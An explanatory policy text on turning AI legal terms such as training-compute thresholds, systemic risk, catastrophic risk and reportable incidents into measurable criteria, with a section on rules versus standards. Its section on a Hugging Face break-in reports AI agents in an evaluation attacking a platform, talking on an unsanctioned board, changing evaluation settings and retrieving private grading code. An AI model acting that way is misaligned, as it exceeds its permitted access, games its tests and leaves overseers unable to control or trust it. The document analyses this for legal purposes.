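# Turning Legal and Policy Terms About AI into Measurable Criteria

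## What it means to turn a legal term into a measurement

Operationalization means turning a term in a law or company policy into something people can check: a quantity or test, a cut-off, and a procedure that different people can apply with the same result. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence need a lot of this because their central terms, such as "frontier model", "systemic risk" and "adequate safeguards", refer to things that nobody can observe directly.

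The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can't apply this definition before training a model, because there is no official list of what the most advanced models can do and the developer's own model does not exist yet. In practice, the developer uses *Article 51*, under which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer estimates how many operations the training will take and compares the estimate with this threshold to learn whether it has to notify the European Commission.

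### Models, training and compute

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a large mathematical function. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, software feeds the model a vast number of examples, mostly text, measures how far each prediction is from the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Later rounds of training, on more selective material or with rewards for good answers, turn the predictor into a useful assistant. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations involved. One operation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over all of training is the model's training compute.

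In these laws, FLOP is the total number of operations that went into a model, not a speed. An Nvidia H100, a chip that appears in a worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, one chip would need about 640 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks. Policy documents sometimes confuse the total with the speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOP as operations per second, which would turn a limit on how much computation went into a model into a limit on how fast the chips ran.

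A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly 159 in March 2026. A safeguard is any precaution that lowers the chance that a model's capabilities cause harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or security that prevents theft of the model's parameters.

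Lawmakers are drawn to compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, usually a power law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants fitted to measurements. Every tenfold increase in compute then divides the error by the same factor. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the error, and a hundred times would remove about 21 percent. Much of this work measures error in predicting text, which is not what worries regulators. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law also describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed. Held, Hall and colleagues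 (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, caution that aggregate tests average over very different material, so their clean trends hide gaps in performance. Their 255 models used at most 10^20 FLOP each, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. The evidence from scaling laws is therefore much stronger for compute as a guide to general ability than as a guide to any one dangerous skill.

### From harm to consequence

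Between the damage a legislature fears and the duty a developer owes there are several steps, and the EU case contains all of them.

| Link | In the EU case |
|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| Legal term | "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" |
| Construct | High-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
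| Proxy | Training compute |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP |
| Measuring procedure | The developer's own estimate, made before the main training run starts |
| Consequence | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, and duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |

A construct is the thing a legal term refers to, which nobody can observe directly, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in its place. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow this vocabulary from the social sciences and illustrate it with socioeconomic status. Researchers can't observe a person's status directly, so they may measure income instead, which requires an assumption about how the two are related. A threshold is the value of a measure at which a legal or policy consequence begins. A trigger is a threshold or finding together with the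 duty it sets off.

Careful work later in the chain cannot correct an early error. If a legislature defines harm in terms of mass deaths and billion-dollar losses, an agency applying that definition will not capture discrimination, however well it measures. The construct can also be poorly chosen. The EU ties systemic risk to capabilities that are high relative to other models, but how dangerous a model is does not depend on how it compares with others. A model equal to GPT-5 would have been at the top of Epoch AI's scale in August 2025 and more than eight points below the top seven months later, though it could do just as much damage. The European Commission accepts this consequence of the wording and declines in its guidelines to read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level.

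Compute is in turn a rough guide to capability. The Act's drafters called it "one of the relevant approximations" in the preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The measure can produce false positives, catching models that the legal term does not fit. The Commission's example is a model that was trained with 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech. That is ten times the amount of compute at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The measure can also produce false negatives, missing models that the term does fit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points to smaller models that outperform larger ones after targeted training. The threshold can also become outdated, because a number that separates the leading models from the rest in one year may not do so in the next. The drafters called theirs an initial threshold for that reason.

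Even a sound proxy gives wrong results if it is measured badly. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from the British benefits system Universal Credit, which Human Rights Watch had reported. The system measured income over a rolling one-month window, so a claimant with a monthly wage of £1,000, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, appeared to earn £2,000 a month and lost benefit. Income was a defensible thing to measure, but the window was wrong. Measurement error also matters for AI compute, where the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

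Finally, a legal duty may do little about the harm it was meant to address. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives the example of a licence that requires safety tests before release. If the tests are unreliable, the products are no safer and the public gains a false sense of security.

These errors accumulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several such layers easily become disconnected from their purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 models exceed a compute line, that 80 of them have the capabilities the legislature had in mind, and that 60 of those 80 pose the risk it feared. If none of the other 20 pose that risk, the line covers 40 models needlessly, even though each proxy seems fairly accurate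 by itself.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that separates a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure what the definition describes, and the resulting measurements. They use "operationalization" only for building the instruments, while policy writers mostly use it for the whole translation. The framework helps identify what a disagreement is about. People who disagree about whether systemic risk should include harm to fundamental rights are debating the definition, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Whether 10^25 FLOP picks out the most advanced models is a question about the instrument, and data can settle much of it. People who disagree about the harm will make little progress by arguing about the number, and Jacobs and Wallach add that disputes over values become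 harder for the affected public to join once experts conduct them in mathematics.

### Three uses of a criterion

Lawmakers use criteria to decide which developers a law covers, when a duty begins, and whether a developer has met it. A measure that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

A test of coverage has to be inexpensive to apply, because many developers will need it just to learn that they have no duties under the law. The Commission's guidelines give much the same reason for preferring conditions that are simple to check. Some false positives are acceptable if the duties are light or the developer can contest the result. False negatives are harder to correct, because a developer outside the law files nothing and the regulator may never learn that the model deserved scrutiny. Critics of the current compute thresholds also object to over-inclusion, which the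 Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The size of that burden depends on what the law requires, since an annual audit costs a good deal more than a notification.

Timing matters most in choosing which measurement should trigger a duty. Developers plan and allocate compute before a large training run, so the Commission can ask them to estimate it then and to give notice before training is complete. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but evidence of it arrives later, and Recital 111 of the Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release. A trigger that comes a month early wastes some effort, but one that comes after release is too late for the most effective precautions,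 and if anyone can download the model's parameters, there may be no later opportunity to contain the risk.

Counting operations can't show that a filter works, so determining whether a developer has met a duty requires a different kind of evidence. The main error to avoid is a false pass, which leads a regulator to relax about a model that needed more work. Illinois will require annual independent audits of leading developers. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), these audits check whether companies comply with their own published standards. An auditor can do that fairly objectively, but a developer with modest commitments may pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

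Keeping these purposes apart limits the arguments a developer can make. In its guidelines, the Commission rules out the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its safeguards are so good. Safeguards can help the developer meet its duty to reduce risk, but they do not take the model out of the class to which the duty applies.

### Who does the translating

Legislators make the first choices, and four statutes matter most. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to follow California's language, imposes similar duties. Illinois's SB 315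 also requires audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A number in a statute carries democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court than one in a regulation, but changing it takes another statute unless the legislature has delegated that power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can revise a definition faster and usually know the subject better. The EU legislature combined some of these advantages by writing the 10^25 threshold into the AI Act and requiring the Commission, under Article 51, to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Agencies also have to enforce the definition. The EU's AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three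 weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which required the office to know which models those were.

Standards bodies and the drafters of codes of practice supply the detail that statutes omit, with mixed success. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found in 2024 that guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO offered useful principles but often too little technical detail to assess compliance objectively. The EU relies on a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, but parts of the Code need further translation into criteria that can be checked. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses ordinary methods of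 legal interpretation to turn one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, into a detailed checklist. The checklist doesn't produce a numerical score, but a company and an inspector can both use it.

Developers do much of the measuring themselves and write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise. They need to know in advance what the law requires of them, since a firm facing a vague definition may spend too much on compliance or break the law without meaning to. They also gain or lose depending on where a legal threshold is set. CSIS finds that the state proposals which became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, so a choice one company made for itself can become a legal duty for its competitors. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) makes the related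 point that public bodies' implicit decisions about measurement shape policy. For example, a developer whose model is near a computation threshold may owe the regulator a risk assessment only if the computation that produced the model's training data is counted.

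## Stating the harm: systemic risk, catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

The EU AI Act and the American state laws describe the harm they target differently. The EU definition lists broad public interests and contains no number. California's definition measures harm in casualties and dollars, and covers only a short list of causes. Both the EU and California separately define the incidents that developers must report.

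### The EU definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets several conditions for a systemic risk. There must be a risk, which the Act defines elsewhere as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

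The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider three meanings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The first covers only categories of risk that the most advanced models alone pose. Very little qualifies, because older models also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second covers any risk from abilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, and so includes large-scale discrimination and false statements. Hacker and colleagues would welcome that result, but they conclude that the Act better supports the third meaning, under which a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

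Suppose a would-be attacker has a 3 percent chance of success with older models and a 12 percent chance with the newest model (both figures are invented). The increase makes the risk specific to the newest model. If the older models already gave the attacker a 12 percent chance, the risk would not count as systemic under the Act, although the attacker would be just as dangerous.

The reference to the EU market is also awkward because, read narrowly, it would cover a harm to human dignity or to an election only if the harm also had economic effects. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the reference may come from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. They prefer a broader reading, which treats the protection of rights as part of how the EU constitutes its market, but they concede that the wording does not settle the matter.

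Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to make a model one "with systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines classify a model this way as soon as it has them. Hacker and colleagues argue that they are necessary but not sufficient, because Article 3(65) also requires significant harm and the potential to spread. Otherwise, they say, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would count as systemically risky even if it posed no such risk.

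The Commission partly agrees with Hacker and colleagues. It accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may, exceptionally, pose no systemic risk, but it doesn't accept safeguards as the reason, which is the example Hacker and colleagues use. The Commission has the stronger case on safeguards. Users can remove a model's guardrails and thieves can copy its parameters. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists both weaknesses as possible sources of systemic risk. Also, if good safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk class, its developer would no longer be legally required to maintain them.

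### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Code turns the broad definition into something a developer can work through. Every developer that signs its safety chapter must assess four specified risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials, which a model might make easier or more damaging
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
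- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

In the Act's preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* also mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to economic security and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Under the Code, developers must consider these, along with privacy, the environment, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power, when they compile their own list of further risks. Each developer decides which of these further risks are systemic, but the four specified risks are compulsory.

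Hacker and colleagues describe this as a compromise. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to focus on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention for fundamental rights, where harm may be more likely in the near term but costs are harder for developers to predict. Hacker and colleagues see a gap in the outcome, because it is uncertain whether developers or the AI Office will examine discrimination at all.

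Drafters of a code can't fully fix the omission of discrimination by adding it to the compulsory list, because Article 3(65) of the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, a model might rank job applicants for thousands of employers and mark down one ethnic group. If older models have the same bias, the developer can argue that the risk falls outside the Act's definition, however many people lose work.

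### What systemic risk means in finance

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker and colleagues cite a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott, in which it refers to breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the classic case, local failures set off others until the whole financial system was in trouble. A 2010 EU regulation likewise refers to disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

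By that standard, the AI Act's use of the term is odd. One of the Code's central cases is a terrorist making a pathogen with a model's help, which could kill thousands of people without setting off a chain of institutional failures. But hundreds of lenders might adopt modest models built on similar data, and the models might all misjudge borrowers in the same way at the same time. A financial regulator would recognise that as systemic, but Article 3(65) would not apply if none of the models matched the most advanced ones.

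Hacker and colleagues recommend separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate. A legislature could then limit expensive duties to large models for practical reasons, without implying that smaller ones are harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly this way. It applies its heaviest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a separate article lists the risks they must assess.

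### Casualties, dollars and causes

California put numbers into the definition of harm itself. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

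- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

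According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its thresholds are also more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The bill text from the New York State Senate repeats California's three exclusions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, the future SB 315 regime.

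Both California and New York began with a higher casualty figure. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 puts it at more than 100 people, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that New York's original bill defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The casualty figure later fell by half, while the dollar figure stayed about the same. SB 53's legislative findings do not explain either number, and it is hard to see how data alone could have produced them. They reflect a political judgment about how severe an event must be for the law to apply.

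The wording around the numbers matters at least as much. One incident that seriously injures 51 people is large enough, but three separate incidents that injure 40 each are not. If traders lost $5 billion by following a model's bad advice, the loss would be large enough but would not count, because the definition covers only certain causes. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal personally directed the model also seems to fall outside the definition, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code has no such limit and covers attacks that a model merely makes easier.

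### Probability times severity

SB 53 sets a number for severity but describes probability only with adjectives. A full risk threshold covers both, usually by multiplying them to get expected harm and setting a maximum for the result.

Suppose a regulator allows each model at most one expected death a year, and a developer estimates that releasing its model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is 0.001 × 5,000, or five deaths a year, so the model fails. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to half a death a year and the model passes. Under SB 53, 5,000 deaths would be far above the casualty threshold with or without the better safeguards, and someone would still have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance was "material".

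This approach makes different dangers comparable, gives credit for safeguards that work, and forces whoever sets the limit to say how much risk is too much. Aviation regulators use something like it. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim that an aircraft meets this limit with long records of how components fail.

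Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics, and attackers, unlike components, change their methods when a defence works. If experts in the example put the original chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, expected deaths range from 50 a year to 0.05, and the model passes or fails depending on which expert the regulator believes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

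Regulators have mostly avoided that decision. Few officials would want to defend a published limit on expected deaths, because it would show how many deaths the government tolerates. Multiplying probability by deaths also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths as equal to the certain loss of five people, and many voters would disagree. The EU Code requires developers to describe and justify their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, so two companies can comply while accepting different levels of danger.

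### Which incidents developers must report

Reporting duties apply to events, so officials don't have to estimate probabilities, but they still have to decide what kinds of events matter. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

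California uses the term "critical safety incident" and recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

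New York has the same categories but a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states also require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this duty for New York.

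| Regime | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model parameters | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
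| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The EU periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that. California's 15-day period starts on discovery of the incident.

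According to SB 53's findings, reporting should keep the government informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The definitions serve that aim poorly, since three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred already. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises other gaps that Gomez and colleagues found. SB 53 has no way to combine related incidents that are too small to qualify individually, no duty to report near misses and no means of escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. The EU Code does a little better on near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can be grounds for a developer to reassess its safety framework, and relevant patterns of near misses belong in its incident reports, but a near miss alone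 does not require a report.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Such behaviour was not unique to OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute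 recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs.

The break-in fits California's list of causes well. It was a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and the agents got around limits that OpenAI had set. But nothing in these accounts suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it was not a catastrophe in the statute's sense. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic *risk*, because that definition covers what a model might foreseeably do.

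Whether the episode was a critical safety incident depends almost entirely on the deception clause, since the other three kinds of incident require an injury or a catastrophe. The clause has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but it probably does not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The changed settings and the message board look like subversion of controls. It is less clear that the agents used "deceptive techniques", because an agent can ignore a restriction without misleading anyone about it. The state would also need to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A reasonable lawyer could argue either side. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

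In the EU, the event is clear evidence of two of the Code's four risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Whether it is a reportable incident is less certain. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and the break-in seems to be one. But Article 3(49) of the Act does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate harm, and the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A cautious developer would report within five days. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the breach was a near miss because it caused no serious harm to property and infringed no fundamental-rights obligation.

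California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). That allegation does not depend on 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. A court would have to decide what OpenAI should have expected from its agents and whether its precautions were good enough, and it could not decide either question from the figures in SB 53.

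## Choosing between a fixed rule and an open standard

California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends partly on whether more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury. Legal theorists call the casualty threshold a rule, because lawmakers fixed its content in advance, and adequacy a standard, because a judge or regulator settles its content later by applying it to particular facts. (Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that bodies such as ISO publish.) Most laws use both. SB 53, for example, puts the casualty figure next to the standards "foreseeable" and "material".

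### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this debate is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart observes that a motor car is plainly a vehicle, but that the word alone doesn't determine whether the rule covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. All general words have clear cases and doubtful ones, a feature Hart calls open texture. Careful drafting can reduce the doubtful cases but can't eliminate them, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. If a child brings an electric toy car, somebody has to weigh quiet in the park against the child's pleasure for the first time. A legislature can avoid that choice by defining "vehicle" rigidly, but it then decides such cases before it understands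 the interests involved.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. His objection applies even to numerical thresholds, although 1.1 × 10^25 is greater than 10^25 whatever anyone intended. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. The AI counterpart might be an old model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold but is no longer one of the most advanced models.

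Hart thought that fixed rules work well when one easily identified fact outweighs almost everything else about a case. The law can forbid killing, for example, with a few exceptions such as self-defence. When circumstances vary too much, a legislature can state a general aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an agency write rules for each industry, or it can require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what that meant. Training compute is much less decisive, because most people who knew that a model took 10^25 operations to train would still want to know what it can do. But Hart also pointed out that some rules, such as driving on one side of the road, are useful mainly because everyone can identify the same line, and a compute threshold has some of that value.

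### When a rule repays its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to create because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use because each person deciding how to act, and each official judging the act later, has to work out the answer again.

Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, g the saving each time someone applies the rule instead of the standard, and n the number of cases. The rule is cheaper overall when n × g > F, or

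n > F / g.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule takes $5 million of research and consultation to write and a standard takes $500,000, so the extra cost of writing the rule, F, is $4.5 million. Applying the standard to one model costs the developer and the regulator $100,000 in expert time, and applying the rule costs $10,000, so the saving per case, g, is $90,000. The savings cover the extra cost of writing the rule after 50 cases.

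Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard whose content is decided only after they act gives them less guidance.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The common complaint that rules catch the wrong cases is largely about simple rules. A compute threshold with exceptions for transcription, chess and weather models would still be a rule, and it would catch fewer wrong cases than the threshold alone. It would also take more work to write, and its drafters would have to think of the exceptions in advance.

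### Few models, fast change and irreversible harm

Frontier AI has few of the cases that Kaplow's formula counts. If developers release 25 frontier models a year, the rule in the example takes two years to match the standard's total cost. If the technology makes the rule obsolete after one year, the rule will have cost $5.25 million, while the standard would have cost $3 million. If the rule lasts four years, it costs $6 million and the standard $10.5 million. The choice depends on both the number of models and how long the rule stays correct.

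The choice also depends on the question, since far more developers have to check whether a law covers them than whether their safeguards are adequate. If 500 developers a year had to check their coverage, at the same cost per check, the rule would pay for itself in about five weeks. This is a good reason to decide coverage by a rule even when the law's duties are standards.

The formula leaves out the harm caused by mistakes. Let h be the expected harm per case from the rule's errors minus that from the standard's. The rule is then worthwhile only if n × (g − h) > F. Suppose that in one case out of 1,000, the rule misses a dangerous model that a case-by-case review would have caught, and that a missed model causes $200 million of harm on average. Then h is $200,000, which is more than the $90,000 saving per case, so the rule is a bad choice however many cases there are. If officials applying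 the standard make mistakes that cause more expected harm than the rule's, h is negative and including it strengthens the case for the rule.

Irreversible harm makes h large, but it doesn't automatically favour standards. If a court decides what reasonable care required only after a catastrophe, its decision comes too late to protect the victims. Developers may also take too little care beforehand if the damages could exceed everything they own. A standard can prevent irreversible harm only if a competent person applies it before release, for example by reviewing the developer's evidence that the model is safe. A crude rule applied before release may therefore be better than a sensitive standard applied afterwards.

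### Certainty, fit and gaming

One argument for fixed rules is that developers can quickly tell whether they apply. A company planning a training run can compare its estimate with a fixed number and decide the same day whether to consult a lawyer, which a vague standard doesn't allow. Rules also limit officials' discretion. A regulator with wide discretion may treat a favoured national company more gently than a foreign one, and an outsider will find this hard to prove.

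Legal certainty is less valuable when the rule targets the wrong thing, and some companies need it less than others. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that the few companies building frontier models are rich enough to cope with regulatory uncertainty. They also note that a long list of technical rules can be expensive to check, while some general principles are easy to follow. These arguments are persuasive about the duties of the largest developers, but weak on the question of whom the law covers, because small companies also have to work out whether it applies to them.

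The main advantage of open standards is that they let developers choose the method that best meets the goal. If a law required developers to train their models with human feedback, a common way of teaching models to refuse harmful requests, it would discourage them from looking for something better. Schuett and colleagues point to research suggesting that changing a model's internal representations may work better. They would have standards bodies set objectives, such as a level of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and leave the technique to developers.

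Standards are also harder to game than fixed rules. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of companies exploiting fixed rules. The cars detected the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it than on the road. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run just below a compute threshold, or train a model to do well on a prescribed safety test. Neither tactic would satisfy a duty to make the model safe, provided that duty was enforced.

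Companies can exploit an open standard by arguing for an interpretation that suits them. A developer that interprets its own duty has a strong incentive to conclude that it has complied, and it usually knows much more about the model than the regulator does. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest but say it is unclear which approach this favours. Companies that can't be trusted to interpret principles may also look for loopholes in rules.

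They recommend starting with high-level principles for most duties, having regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The law should become more specific as good practice emerges. Some duties can be set as rules from the start, such as which categories of information a developer must report. They contrast this with US nuclear regulation, where officials began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent serious accidents such as Three Mile Island. Unlike AI regulators, however, nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry.

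Much of this depends on a regulator being able to judge a developer's practices more easily than it can write detailed rules for them. That is plausible, since recognising a poor argument for a model's safety is usually easier than writing a good one. But the regulator needs staff who understand the evidence and have access to it. Without them, a principle in effect leaves developers to regulate themselves, and a clumsy rule would probably do more good.

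California's SB 53 follows a similar approach. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the state as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. They hope this will produce evidence for later laws, because rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting too long may leave society exposed. Hart's point about ignorance of fact leads to much the same strategy.

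### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used both a standard and a rule. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the order's main definition described a "dual-use foundation model" in words. The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards.

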